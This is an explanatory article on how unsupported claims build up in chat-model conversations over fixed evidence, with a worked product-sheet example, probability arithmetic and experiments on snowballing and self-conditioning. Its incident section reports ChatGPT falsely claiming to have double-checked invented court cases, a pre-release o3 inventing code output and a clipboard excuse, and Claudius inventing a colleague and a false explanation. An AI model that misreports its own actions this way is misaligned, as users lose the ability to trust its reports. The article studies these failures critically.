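# How unsupported claims build up over a conversation when the evidence stays fixed

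## How a conversation can outgrow its evidence

A chat model is a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one small piece at a time, adapted for exchanging messages with a person. Companies and researchers often give such a model a fixed body of evidence to answer from, such as a product manual, a bundle of court documents, a photograph, or the profile of a character it is to play. The person may then ask three questions or fifty. Each answer adds factual statements, and the person reasonably expects later answers to agree with them, but the evidence stays the same. After enough turns (a turn is one message from the user and the model's answer), the answers can contain much that is not in the evidence, and the newest may treat an early invention as an established fact.

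Researchers usually call such inventions hallucinations. Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*, a method for checking conversations statement by statement, use the word for generated statements that the available evidence or the conversation itself contradicts or leaves unsupported. Fixed evidence makes the growth of these statements easier to study, because the model has no more evidence at the twentieth question than at the first. In many other long conversations, information arrives gradually. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which the user revealed a mathematics problem bit by bit and models attempted a solution before they had all the details. A wrong answer in those experiments may simply be premature, an explanation that fixed evidence rules out.

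### What the model receives

A chat model usually keeps nothing between answers. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer sends the whole conversation again with every request. A newer option, still in beta, lets the developer send only the new messages while Anthropic's servers hold the conversation for a short time, which changes where the text is stored between requests. The model receives the earlier messages, called the *conversation history*, as input each time it answers.

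The history, the evidence and the new question reach the model as one long text. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a widely used software library, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens", the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Special markers in the sequence show where the user's and the assistant's messages begin, but not how well supported the claims in them are. A sentence that the assistant copied from a manual therefore carries the same marker as one that it made up. The assistant marker also doesn't guarantee that the model wrote the message. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, earlier assistant turns need not come from Claude, and developers may write them themselves.

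A model can learn in training to give a document more weight than its own earlier answers, and a developer can add an instruction to that effect. The format itself does not give documents more weight, and neither do the rankings that AI companies have built for another purpose. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets out levels of authority that decide whose instruction applies when OpenAI, a developer and a user want different things. Such a ranking can settle whether the assistant should answer in French, but not whether a warranty covers a battery, because that depends on the evidence for the claim rather than the rank of whoever made it.

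Chat systems usually send the model the full history, but they don't have to. Huang and colleagues suspected that models rely too much on their own past answers, so they compared full and shorter histories on real conversations, using Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2. They call it context pollution when this reliance spreads reasoning errors, fabrications or stylistic habits from one answer to later ones. In one case, a user asked for code to plot data with a method called UMAP, and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. With the earlier answer in its input, the model reused a distance measure from the UMAP code in the t-SNE code, which caused a bug. Without that answer, it wrote the code correctly.

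### Claims, commitments and support

The *grounding set*, written G, is the evidence that a model has to answer from. Throughout, G does not change during the conversation.

A *claim* is a single factual statement that someone can check for truth or support. One sentence may contain several. Lewis and colleagues' method splits "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" into a claim about embroidery and a claim about what the assistant did not know. The claim about embroidery is a *presupposition*, which is a claim that a sentence relies on without asserting. "When did the warranty change?" likewise presupposes that the warranty changed. Presuppositions matter a great deal here, and a method that collects only what a model asserts outright will miss them.

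A *commitment* is a claim that the model has asserted or taken for granted and that the user may expect it to stand by in later turns. The idea comes from the study of human conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) describes a family of theories on which speaking creates commitments between speaker and hearer, much as a promise does. Someone who lies is committed to what he said even though he doesn't believe it. The term therefore suits a chat model, because we can identify its commitments from the conversation alone, without attributing beliefs to it.

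Write C_t for the set of all commitments after turn t. Some of them follow from the evidence and some do not. An *unsupported claim* is one that does not follow from G, and U_t is the set of unsupported claims among the commitments:

U_t = {c in C_t : c does not follow from G}

Unless the model withdraws a claim, C_t and U_t can only grow or stay the same size. *MedBench v5* (2026), a benchmark for medical models, uses a similar notation. A judge compares the claims in each response with the clinical facts released so far and collects the unsupported ones. In that benchmark, however, the facts arrive over time, and each set of claims comes from one response, while C_t includes claims from the whole conversation.

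An unsupported claim may still be true, because an assistant can guess correctly, but a reader who trusts the assistant to report the evidence is getting a guess instead. Unsupported claims usually don't contradict the evidence either. When annotators working with Lewis and colleagues labelled 888 claims from 140 conversations, they found 213 that lacked evidence and only 8 that the evidence contradicted, even though the team had deliberately added conversations likely to contain contradictions. More than half of the conversations included replies by GPT-2 or T5, so the counts are out of date for current models, but they show why checking only for contradictions catches so few unsupported claims.

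The alternative to an unsupported claim is *abstention*, a reply that the evidence does not settle the question. "The sheet does not mention this" is itself a claim, but G can support it.

### A product sheet with five facts

Suppose that a shop runs a support assistant for a portable speaker. The case is an invented one. The assistant's entire grounding set is a product sheet with five facts:

1. The speaker weighs 540 grams.
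2. The battery lasts 12 hours on one charge.
3. The speaker charges through a USB-C port.
4. The casing resists splashes.
5. The warranty lasts two years from purchase.

A customer first asks how long the battery lasts, and the assistant correctly answers 12 hours. In turn 2, the customer asks whether the warranty covers the battery. The sheet gives the length of the warranty but not what it covers. The assistant answers that the warranty lasts two years and covers the battery, but the coverage is a guess. The guess is plausible and would be true of some speakers.

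In the third question, the customer takes the guess for granted and asks how to make a warranty claim for the battery. The assistant explains that the customer posts the speaker to the maker with the receipt and the maker fits a new battery. None of this procedure is on the sheet. In turn 4, the customer asks what a replacement would cost if the battery failed after 20 months. The assistant replies that it would cost nothing, because 20 months is less than two years. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the guess from turn 2, which no one has re-examined.

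In turn 5 the customer asks what information the sheet gives about the battery. The assistant replies that, according to the sheet, the battery lasts 12 hours and the two-year warranty covers it. This is a different kind of error, because the assistant now attributes its own guess from turn 2 to the sheet. The maker may in fact cover the battery, which would make the guess correct, but the claim about the sheet would still be false. Turn 6 is harmless, since the customer asks for the weight and learns that it is 540 grams.

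| Turn | New commitments | Do they follow from G? | Size of C_t | Size of U_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The battery lasts 12 hours on one charge | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | The warranty lasts two years | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | The warranty covers the battery | No: a guess | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | The maker fits a new battery if the customer posts the speaker with the receipt | No: built on the guess | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | A battery that fails after 20 months costs nothing to replace | No: inferred from the guess | 5 | 3 |
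| 5 | The sheet contains the battery cover | No: false | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | The speaker weighs 540 grams | Yes | 7 | 4 |

The evidence G contains the same five facts at the end of the conversation as at the start, but the assistant has made seven commitments, and four of them lack support. Turn 6 neither added to the unsupported claims in U_t nor removed any. A *per-turn check*, which tests one answer at a time for support in the evidence, would therefore pass the last answer even though the customer is left with four unsupported claims. A *conversation-level check* follows claims across turns and judges the conversation as a whole.

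If the assistant had abstained in turn 2 and replied that the sheet does not cover the point, the customer would have had little reason to ask how to claim for the battery, and would have asked the question about 20 months differently. The unsupported answer therefore did part of its damage by influencing the customer's later questions.

A short sheet makes unsupported claims more likely as the conversation goes on. Once the customer has asked about the five facts it contains (weight, battery life, charging, splashes and the length of the warranty), nearly every new question is about something the sheet doesn't cover. The assistant then has to abstain more and more often, or make things up if it always gives an informative answer.

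### Why nobody objects

The customer in the example had no reason to think that the assistant was guessing, and let the claim stand. People often do this, and philosophers of language have described in detail how it happens. Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, starts from the information that the parties to a conversation treat as shared. He defines a proposition as *common ground* in a group if all members accept it for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe this, and so on. Acceptance is weaker than belief. To accept something is to treat it as true for some reason, which can simply be to make the conversation easier.

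New material often enters the common ground without anyone asserting it. Suppose Alice tells Bob that she cannot come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob did not know she had a sister, but he does not question it, since people generally know whether they have sisters. From then on, both treat the sister's existence as shared information. This is *accommodation*, in which something becomes common ground because one party recognises that the other already takes it to be so. The philosopher David Lewis named it in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979). His rule is that if someone says something that requires a missing presupposition, then, other things being equal and within certain limits, that presupposition comes into existence at that moment, provided that nobody objects. Lewis contrasts conversation with baseball. A batter who walks to first base after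 three balls has broken the rules, and his walking does not turn three balls into four, whereas the score of a conversation tends to shift so that whatever people say counts as correct play.

People can also accommodate a claim that one of them knows to be false. In another of Stalnaker's examples, Alice says at a party that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows that the glass holds mineral water, but he may well let the mistake pass, because the description still picks out the right man and a correction would only distract.

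The support conversation has features of both cases. The customer takes the assistant's word about the battery, much as Bob takes Alice's about her sister, because the assistant has the sheet and presumably knows what is on it. When the customer then asks how to claim for the battery, they presuppose that it is covered. The assistant answers without objecting, so by David Lewis's rule the cover becomes part of what both take for granted. The martini was incidental to Alice's remark, but the warranty is what the customer wants to know about. If the assistant lets the assumption pass out of politeness, the customer could end up paying for a repair.

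Stalnaker and David Lewis wrote about people, and their account fits the customer better than it fits the assistant. At most, it gives a reason to expect similar behaviour from the assistant, because models learn from text that people wrote, and in such text speakers mostly build on what nobody has challenged. Only experiments can establish whether a model does the same with claims it has invented.

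### Where the claim began

In the product-sheet example, the model introduced the unsupported claim, but the customer could have introduced it by opening the conversation with a question about how to use the two-year battery warranty. If the assistant explains the procedure without questioning the warranty, the same claim enters C_t and can have the same consequences as in the original conversation.

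Benchmarks cover both false claims that start with the user and those that start with the model. *MM-Snowball* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, uses a scripted conversation in which the user's third question assumes that the picture contains something it does not. The fourth question refers to that thing with a word such as "it" or "they", which the model can interpret from the conversation history but not from the picture. The fifth asks for an inference about the absent thing. *HalluHard* (2026) tests models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 for false claims that the models themselves introduce. In those tests, 3–20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared in later turns.

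The two failures call for different responses. The model needs to abstain when the evidence runs out, rather than build on its own guesses, but it needs to object when a user states a false premise. Objecting means contradicting someone, and models have a known tendency to agree with the people they talk to, which researchers call sycophancy. A model could be good at one and poor at the other. A single question does not always show which failure occurred. Turn 3 of the speaker conversation, read alone, looks like it comes from a customer with a mistaken idea about the warranty, but the earlier turns show that the customer got the idea from the assistant.

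### Accumulation and feedback

Unsupported claims can build up in a conversation for two distinct reasons, which simple arithmetic can tell apart. The numbers below are illustrative and don't describe any actual model.

An assistant might have a 5% chance of making a new unsupported claim in each turn, regardless of earlier turns, and never make more than one per turn. Over 20 turns, it has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of making none and a 64% chance of making at least one. The expected number is 20 × 0.05 = 1.0. In this process, called *accumulation*, the assistant is as reliable in turn 20 as in turn 1, and U_t grows only because the conversation continues and nothing removes earlier unsupported claims.

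Now let each earlier unsupported claim add 10 percentage points to the chance of a new one. With none so far the chance is 5%, after one it is 15%, after two 25%. This is *feedback*. The expected total after each turn is 1.1 times the total before it, plus 0.05, which comes to 0.5 × (1.1ⁿ − 1) after n turns. For 20 turns that is about 2.9. (A chance cannot exceed 100%, and a few conversations reach that limit; taking it into account lowers the figure to 2.8.)

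| Turns | Chance of at least one unsupported claim, with or without feedback | Expected number without feedback | Expected number with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.00 | 2.9 |

Feedback does not change the chance that a conversation contains an unsupported claim, because it begins only after the first one appears. Among conversations with at least one unsupported claim, the average number at the end is 1.6 without feedback and between four and five with it. Only feedback compounds the way interest does. The share of conversations with at least one unsupported claim is therefore not enough to distinguish feedback from simple accumulation. A rising total does not prove feedback either, because accumulation alone also produces one.

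*Snowballing* is one form of feedback, in which an early false claim leads the model to make further false claims that justify it or build on it. The free replacement in turn 4 would be an example if the warranty did not cover the battery. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and tested ChatGPT and GPT-4, both long since superseded. In one example, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not a prime number and gave the factorisation 13 × 745, which actually equals 9685. When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 answered that it is not. The false claim and its justification appeared in a single answer, but the mechanism that Zhang and colleagues proposed also applies to longer exchanges, because once a wrong answer is in the input, text that agrees with it fits best.

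*Self-conditioning* is the broader tendency of a model to become more likely to err because its own earlier errors are in its input. The new error need not be related to the old ones. Suppose the assistant in the example had given the wrong weight in turn 6, but would have given the right one with a history without errors. That would be self-conditioning without snowballing, since the weight neither justifies nor builds on the claim about the battery cover. Repetition differs from both, because an assistant that repeats in turn 9 what it said in turn 2 adds no new member to U_t. *MedBench v5* groups persistence and the contamination of later reasoning as propagation, which makes scoring simpler but doesn't show how much of the total is feedback.

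Even a clear link between early and late errors does not prove feedback, in which early errors cause later ones. Suppose that half of all conversations concern easy sheets, with a constant 1% chance of an unsupported claim per turn, and half concern difficult ones, with a constant 9% chance. There is no feedback here, yet a conversation with an unsupported claim in turn 1 has an 8.2% chance of another in turn 2, against 4.8% for the rest, if the observer does not know which sheets are difficult. The link appears because an early error is a sign that the sheet is difficult. The error rate can also rise from turn to turn as questions drift into the gaps of a short sheet, even if the assistant pays no attention to its earlier mistakes. To show feedback, an experimenter has to hold the evidence and the question fixed and change only the history, which is easy because developers can write the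 assistant's earlier turns themselves.

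## Three recorded conversations in which a model defended its own inventions

Real conversations have followed the same pattern as the one about the speaker, and three of them were recorded in enough detail to trace from one claim to the next. The oldest took place in early 2023 with a version of ChatGPT. The other two took place in the spring of 2025, one with a test version of OpenAI's o3 and the other with a shopkeeping agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Newer models have since replaced all three.

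### A lawyer asks whether his cases are real

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, allows two years for such a claim, and Avianca argued that Mata had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to reply that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the two-year limit. He could not search federal cases in his firm's legal database, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine.

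The judge, Castel (2023), reviewed the chat history in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*. Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that a defendant's bankruptcy pauses the time limit. ChatGPT answered that this depended on the country of the lawsuit, then stated that a bankruptcy filing does pause it. It cited no cases, and Schwartz asked for supporting case law. *Memorandum of Law* (Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger, 2023), the brief that Schwartz's lawyers filed in his defence, reports that ChatGPT replied that several American courts had ruled this way and gave three examples with citations, summaries and long, favourable quotations. Schwartz then asked for specific holdings and more cases, and "the chatbot complied by making them up", according to Castel.

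When ChatGPT made its first false claim, it had no documents to draw on, only what it had retained from training and a series of questions that presupposed the existence of the cases Schwartz was looking for. His later questions asked for more detail but added no evidence. When he asked to see *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, one of the invented decisions, ChatGPT answered "Certainly!" and produced what it called a brief excerpt. A court opinion needs parties, judges, a history and precedents, so each excerpt added many new claims. The version of *Varghese* that Schwartz later filed names three judges and relies on six precedents that do not exist under the citations given. ChatGPT also supplied an excerpt from one of those precedents. Another invented decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as a precedent.

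The details of *Varghese* contradict each other. It opens as a claim by Susan Varghese over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then becomes the case of Anish Varghese, whom an airline had refused to let board a flight in Bangkok. ChatGPT maintained that the case existed but gave no consistent account of it.

Schwartz's firm filed its argument on 1 March 2023. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases it cited, and in April the court ordered the firm to provide copies. Schwartz went back to ChatGPT for six of them and filed the excerpts it gave him.

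Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. Willison (2023) transcribed the screenshots in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*. ChatGPT said that the case was real. When Schwartz asked for its source, it apologised for the earlier confusion and replied that "upon double-checking" it had found that the case does exist, on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. It also said, when asked, that the other cases were real. The questions thus led ChatGPT to claim falsely that the two databases contained the case and that it had checked. Willison points out that ChatGPT could not double-check anything. He suggests that it wrote a likely continuation, since people who are asked whether they are sure often answer that they have checked.

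Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of when he asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real. His affidavit of May 2023 implied that its assurance had misled him before he filed. In his June declaration, reprinted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*, he wrote that he asked only after the court's order of 4 May, when he already suspected the answer. Castel treated the contradiction as a sign of bad faith. It matters less for judging ChatGPT's answers, because whenever Schwartz asked, his questions in the screenshots contain nothing that could have helped it tell a real case from an invented one.

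The affair ended with evidence from outside the conversation. The clerk of the federal appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that no party of that name had appeared there since at least 2010, and the docket number belonged to a different case. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, the colleague who had signed the filings, and their firm. Schwartz had good evidence much earlier, when he looked up *Varghese* himself and could not find it. He too explained the missing case away with a further assumption, telling the court he had supposed it might be unpublished or hard to get.

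### A prime number and a program that never ran

Before OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the research laboratory Transluce tested an early version that had no tool for running code. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model often claimed to have run code anyway.

In one conversation, the user asked for a random prime number and o3 supplied one. When the user questioned it, o3 claimed overwhelming statistical evidence that the number was prime. When the user pressed further, o3 claimed to have checked the number with SymPy, a Python mathematics library, and displayed the program's supposed output, including running times. Up to this point the user had expressed doubt but added no facts, while o3 had added a claimed test and then a detailed record of it.

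The user then added a new fact, that the number is divisible by 3, which anyone can confirm by checking that the sum of its digits is divisible by 3. o3 gave up the claim that this number was prime but still claimed to have run a program. To explain why a tested number had turned out wrong, it said that it had generated a real prime but typed it incorrectly, and it attributed the mistake to a clipboard error. It said it could not provide the original because it had already closed the interpreter, the program that runs Python code.

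This is a case of snowballing: the correction removed one unsupported claim and led to at least three new ones. It also shows why a partial correction can leave a user worse off. Someone who caught the arithmetic error would now have a story about a clipboard that nobody can test, because the interpreter has supposedly been closed. The sequence ended without o3 admitting that it had run nothing.

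Chowdhury and colleagues hypothesize that o3 may invent these explanations because it no longer has access to its earlier reasoning. o3 writes out reasoning before it answers, but the system discards that reasoning before the next turn. When a user asks how o3 found the number, the reasoning is no longer in its input, so if the model answers anyway, it has to make up an account that fits the visible answer. This hypothesis is plausible, but ChatGPT did much the same in 2023, although it had no hidden reasoning to discard.

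### The colleague who did not exist

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month. Anthropic set up the shop with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, and nicknamed the agent Claudius. Claudius could search the web, set prices, write emails and talk to customers on Slack. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history was too long to fit in the model's input.

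Claudius kept receiving new messages, so its evidence was less fixed than a product sheet. But its instructions were clear that it was a digital agent and that people at Andon Labs would do the physical work.

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs. When an employee pointed out that no such person worked there, Claudius threatened to look for other restocking services. That night it claimed to have signed the original contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the television series. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing "a navy blue blazer with a red tie", as quoted in The Decoder. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry anything, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

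Unlike Schwartz, the employees did supply evidence, and it contradicted what Claudius had said. Its next claims still went further. Having a conversation with a colleague doesn't require a body, but signing a contract at an address does, and making a delivery in a blazer requires one that can walk around the office. Anthropic writes that it does not know what set the episode off, so it is unclear whether one claim led to the next. The company also notes that its setup was somewhat deceptive. For instance, Claudius had been told it was using email when it was using Slack. Because some of the evidence was false, this episode is a less clear example than the other two.

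Claudius stopped claiming to be a person after it worked out that the date was 1 April and invented an explanation for the claim. Its notes, which it could consult later, recorded a meeting at which security staff told it that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke. The meeting never happened, and the date, which anyone could check, showed only that it was April Fool's Day. Claudius passed the explanation on to the employees and went back to running the shop.

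### What a confirmation is worth

Schwartz's question to ChatGPT would have been reasonable to ask a librarian, who could look up the answer. A model without access to a database can only generate another answer from the same training and the same conversation. That answer is useful as evidence only to the extent that the model rarely answers yes when asked whether a nonexistent case is real.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a model's citations are real. When asked, the model confirms 95% of the real ones and 90% of the fake ones. After a yes, the chance that a citation is real is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%, so the user has learned almost nothing. If the model instead searches a reliable database and confirms 95% of the real citations but only 5% of the fake ones, a yes raises the chance from 50% to 95%, even though the reply may use the same words.

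Asking again can help when the model already has the answer or can work it out, and a fresh conversation may make that easier. GPT-4 rejected its own false factor of 9677 when asked about it separately, because it could do the division. But asking again adds no evidence, so ChatGPT could not have worked out by further reflection whether a judge had signed an opinion in *Varghese*.

A tool changes this, because if a model runs a Python program to test a number, the result becomes part of its input and can contradict what it said before. OpenAI's system card for o3, which describes the model and its safety tests, lists Python and web browsing among the released version's tools. The user still cannot tell from the answer alone whether a program ran, since o3 invented output that included running times. A log kept by the system that runs the tools would show whether it did. A model may also have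 a way to check and not use it. Claudius could send Andon Labs questions free of charge, but an employee there had told it about Sarah without being asked.

### Striking cases and missing rates

All three incidents became known because they were strange, expensive or embarrassing. They show that a model can defend its inventions, but we can't tell from them how often it does. Nobody knows how many lawyers asked ChatGPT the same question in 2023 and received a correction. Transluce was looking for false claims, partly with software agents it had built to draw them out. Anthropic's employees were also unusual customers and tried from the start to make Claudius misbehave.

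Larger collections have a similar limit. Damien Charlotin's database listed legal decisions confirming that a lawyer had presented AI-generated inventions to a court. Willison (2025) reported that it held 116 cases on 25 May 2025, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, and 168 by 3 July, in *Trial Court Decides Case Based On AI-Hallucinated Caselaw*. The rise could come from more lawyers using AI, judges becoming more suspicious or more thorough collecting. A count of court decisions also leaves out every conversation that never reached a judge, so, unlike studies that ask models a fixed set of questions, it cannot measure how often models invent citations.

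The incidents are also weak evidence about causes. None of them includes a second conversation with the same question but without the earlier false claim, so ChatGPT might have said *Varghese* was real even without that claim. Willison tried something close to this on 27 May 2023, when he asked ChatGPT 3.5 for a complete summary of the case. Sometimes it wrote a realistic summary, and sometimes it said it could find no information. So the name alone could sometimes be enough to produce an invented case. But Schwartz had done his research about three months earlier, and ChatGPT may have changed since then, so we can't tell from Willison's test how much the earlier conversation affected the answers Schwartz got.

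## Experiments that put a model's own errors in front of it

The recorded incidents don't show whether early false claims caused the later ones or whether the models would have made the later ones anyway. Several teams have studied this in experiments since 2023. They mostly used arithmetic, puzzles and multiple-choice questions, which are easy to mark.

### An answer before its reasons

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the term snowballing, wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4. One set asks whether a number is prime, and the answer is always yes. Another asks whether any US senator represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and the answer is always no. Each question in the third set lists twelve one-way flights and asks whether a traveller can get from one city to another, which is never possible. Whenever a model answered wrongly,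 it went on to justify the answer with a specific claim that a researcher could check, such as a factorisation, a senator's name or a flight.

ChatGPT began its reply with yes or no in 98% of cases and GPT-4 in 96%, before giving any explanation. A model does only a limited amount of computation before each word, and Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical work implying that this is too little for the harder versions of these questions. If so, the first word of the answer to those questions is partly a guess. The guess stays in the text, and an explanation that agrees with a wrong guess has to contain something false.

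The team then opened a new conversation and asked the same model about the false claim alone, for example whether 10733 is divisible by 3.

| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong answers out of 500 | False claims it later rejected | GPT-4: wrong answers out of 500 | False claims it later rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 410 | 97% | 442 | 94% |
| Prime numbers | 339 | 37% | 374 | 93% |
| Senators | 153 | 64% | 435 | 74% |

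Zhang and colleagues report averages of 67% for ChatGPT and 87% for GPT-4. (Their own counts give ChatGPT 64% for senators, and using that figure would lower its average to 66%.) The 2024 published version adds LLaMA2-70B-chat, which rejected 94% of its false claims. All three models are long out of date.

The flight questions come closest to a conversation over a document, because the list of flights is a grounding set and asserting a flight that is not on it is an unsupported claim. In one answer, GPT-4 included a flight from city K to city G that was not on the list. When the team showed GPT-4 the list again and asked only about that flight, it correctly answered that there was none, so an inability to read the list does not explain the invented flight.

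The comparison doesn't show what explains it, because two things changed between the conversations. The wrong answer was gone, and the model had the easier task of checking one claim instead of finding a whole route. The percentages also count only false claims, so a model that tended to answer no would score well without checking anything.

When Zhang and colleagues prompted the models to reason before answering, by adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions, the average error rate fell from 60% to 9% for ChatGPT and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4. But in 55 of its 58 remaining wrong answers, GPT-4 could still reject the false claims when asked about them separately. An early mistake in the reasoning could apparently lead to others, just as a wrong first word could.

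### A running total with planted mistakes

A cleaner test changes the history but not the task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) does this with a task that a model can do without outside knowledge or a plan of its own. At the start, the model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a whole number between −99 and 99, and the dictionary stays the same throughout. In each turn, the user sends a word, and the model looks up the word's number, adds it to the running total and replies with the new total.

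Sinha and colleagues score each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. Suppose that "river" is worth 12, "stone" −5 and "bread" 40, so the correct running totals are 12, 7 and 47. A model that replies 12, 9 and 49 has made one mistake, because 49 is the right result of adding 40 to 9. An old mistake that the model carries forward doesn't count again, so a falling score means that the model is making new ones.

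The scores did fall. Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested got the first turn right almost every time. The models had 4 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size. The best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have a better than even chance of getting through 68. To fail as early as Qwen3-32B did, a model with constant accuracy would have to get only about 95% of turns right, and Qwen3-32B was more accurate than that at the start.

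There were two likely reasons for the decline. Models tend to do worse as their input gets longer, whatever it contains, and the input here grew with every turn. Alternatively, the mistakes in the history might have been producing more mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with replies of their own in the same format. They varied the share of wrong totals in these histories from none to all and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

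At that point every version of the conversation is about equally long and contains the same dictionary. If accuracy is lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when every earlier total is correct, length caused the drop, and any further drop as the share of wrong totals rises comes from the wrong totals. Difficult conversations can't explain that further drop either, because the researchers decided where the mistakes went.

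Both effects appeared. With a perfect history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1. With mistakes in the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell further the more mistakes there were. This further drop is the evidence for self-conditioning, and it meets the requirement for showing feedback because only the history changed.

Larger models coped better with length. Three very large ones, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. They still got worse as the share of planted mistakes rose, so size did not protect them from self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models continue the patterns in their context. This ability is useful when a user gives a few examples of a task, but it also leads a model to make more mistakes after a history full of wrong totals. Larger models are better at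 picking up both kinds of pattern.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in more realistic work by reading annotated failures of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. They estimate that earlier mistakes seemed to lead to later ones in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a set of research tasks, 33% on WebShop, which simulates online shopping, and 48% on ALFWorld, which simulates household chores. These figures are much weaker evidence than the running totals because nobody changed the agents' histories and, as Sinha and colleagues admit, deciding which steps were correct is a matter of judgement.

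### Models that think before they answer

All the models so far had to reply with only the total. Many newer models, like o3, first write out their reasoning, usually called thinking. Developers train them to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. As with o3, the system deleted the thinking before the next turn.

With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models no longer self-conditioned. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same regardless of the share of mistakes in the history, even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may train a model to produce the right answer instead of continuing the text in front of it, or that the model may start afresh each turn because its earlier reasoning has been removed. They found no references to earlier answers in the models' thinking. The dictionary and the words were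 all still in the input, so a model could work out the total without relying on its earlier answers.

Gemma3 models told to reason step by step still self-conditioned, so writing out steps was not enough by itself. That comparison can't show which of the two reasons is right, because the Gemma3 models both lacked the special training and kept their old reasoning in the history. When the researchers removed the old reasoning, the models stopped reasoning altogether. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals at every turn didn't solve the problem either. It helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text soon filled up their input. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and often made mistakes in the checking itself.

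Sinha and colleagues write that thinking "fixes" self-conditioning, but they tested this on only one family of models and one task. In a different experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also thinks before it answers, performed considerably worse because of its earlier mistakes.

### The same wrong answer, several times over

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, put wrong answers into conversations in two ways. Either the user suggested one ("I think the correct answer is..."), or the history showed the assistant giving one several times in a row, each time in reply to the same question. Nobody in the conversation said the answer was wrong. Then the user asked the question again.

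The models tested were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Gemini limited to 2,048 thinking tokens. On programming problems, five wrong answers from the assistant lowered accuracy by 36% on average, and a single wrong suggestion from the user lowered it by 45%. On 43 problems about shapes, the assistant's mistakes lowered accuracy by 37% and the user's by 39%. A model that resists flattery and pressure from users could therefore still fail because of its own earlier mistakes.

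On matters of opinion, the models were influenced more by words attributed to the assistant than by the user's. Nam and colleagues asked the three models to agree or disagree with 56 controversial statements. Without any earlier opinion in the conversation, the models departed from their usual position less than 5% of the time. This rose to 18% when the user took the opposite side, and to 28% when the assistant took it in an earlier turn that the researchers had written.

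Models lost more accuracy when wrong answers were repeated. On six multiple-choice tests, three small models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B) lost between 10% and 42% of their accuracy after one wrong answer and between 24% and 62% after five. Nam and colleagues found that how well a model normally did on a question only weakly predicted how well it did after seeing the wrong answers. The model's initial ability mattered less the more often the wrong answer appeared.

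Most of these errors repeated a wrong answer from the conversation history. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, the researchers picked a wrong option at random and gave the models a history in which the assistant chose it ten times. When the models then answered wrongly, they gave that same option between 75% and 99% of the time, depending on the model. A model choosing at random among the three wrong options would give it a third of the time. The models copied harmless answers too. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave about 49 different replies when asked an open-ended question 50 times, but only 8 on average when the history contained the same reply five times.

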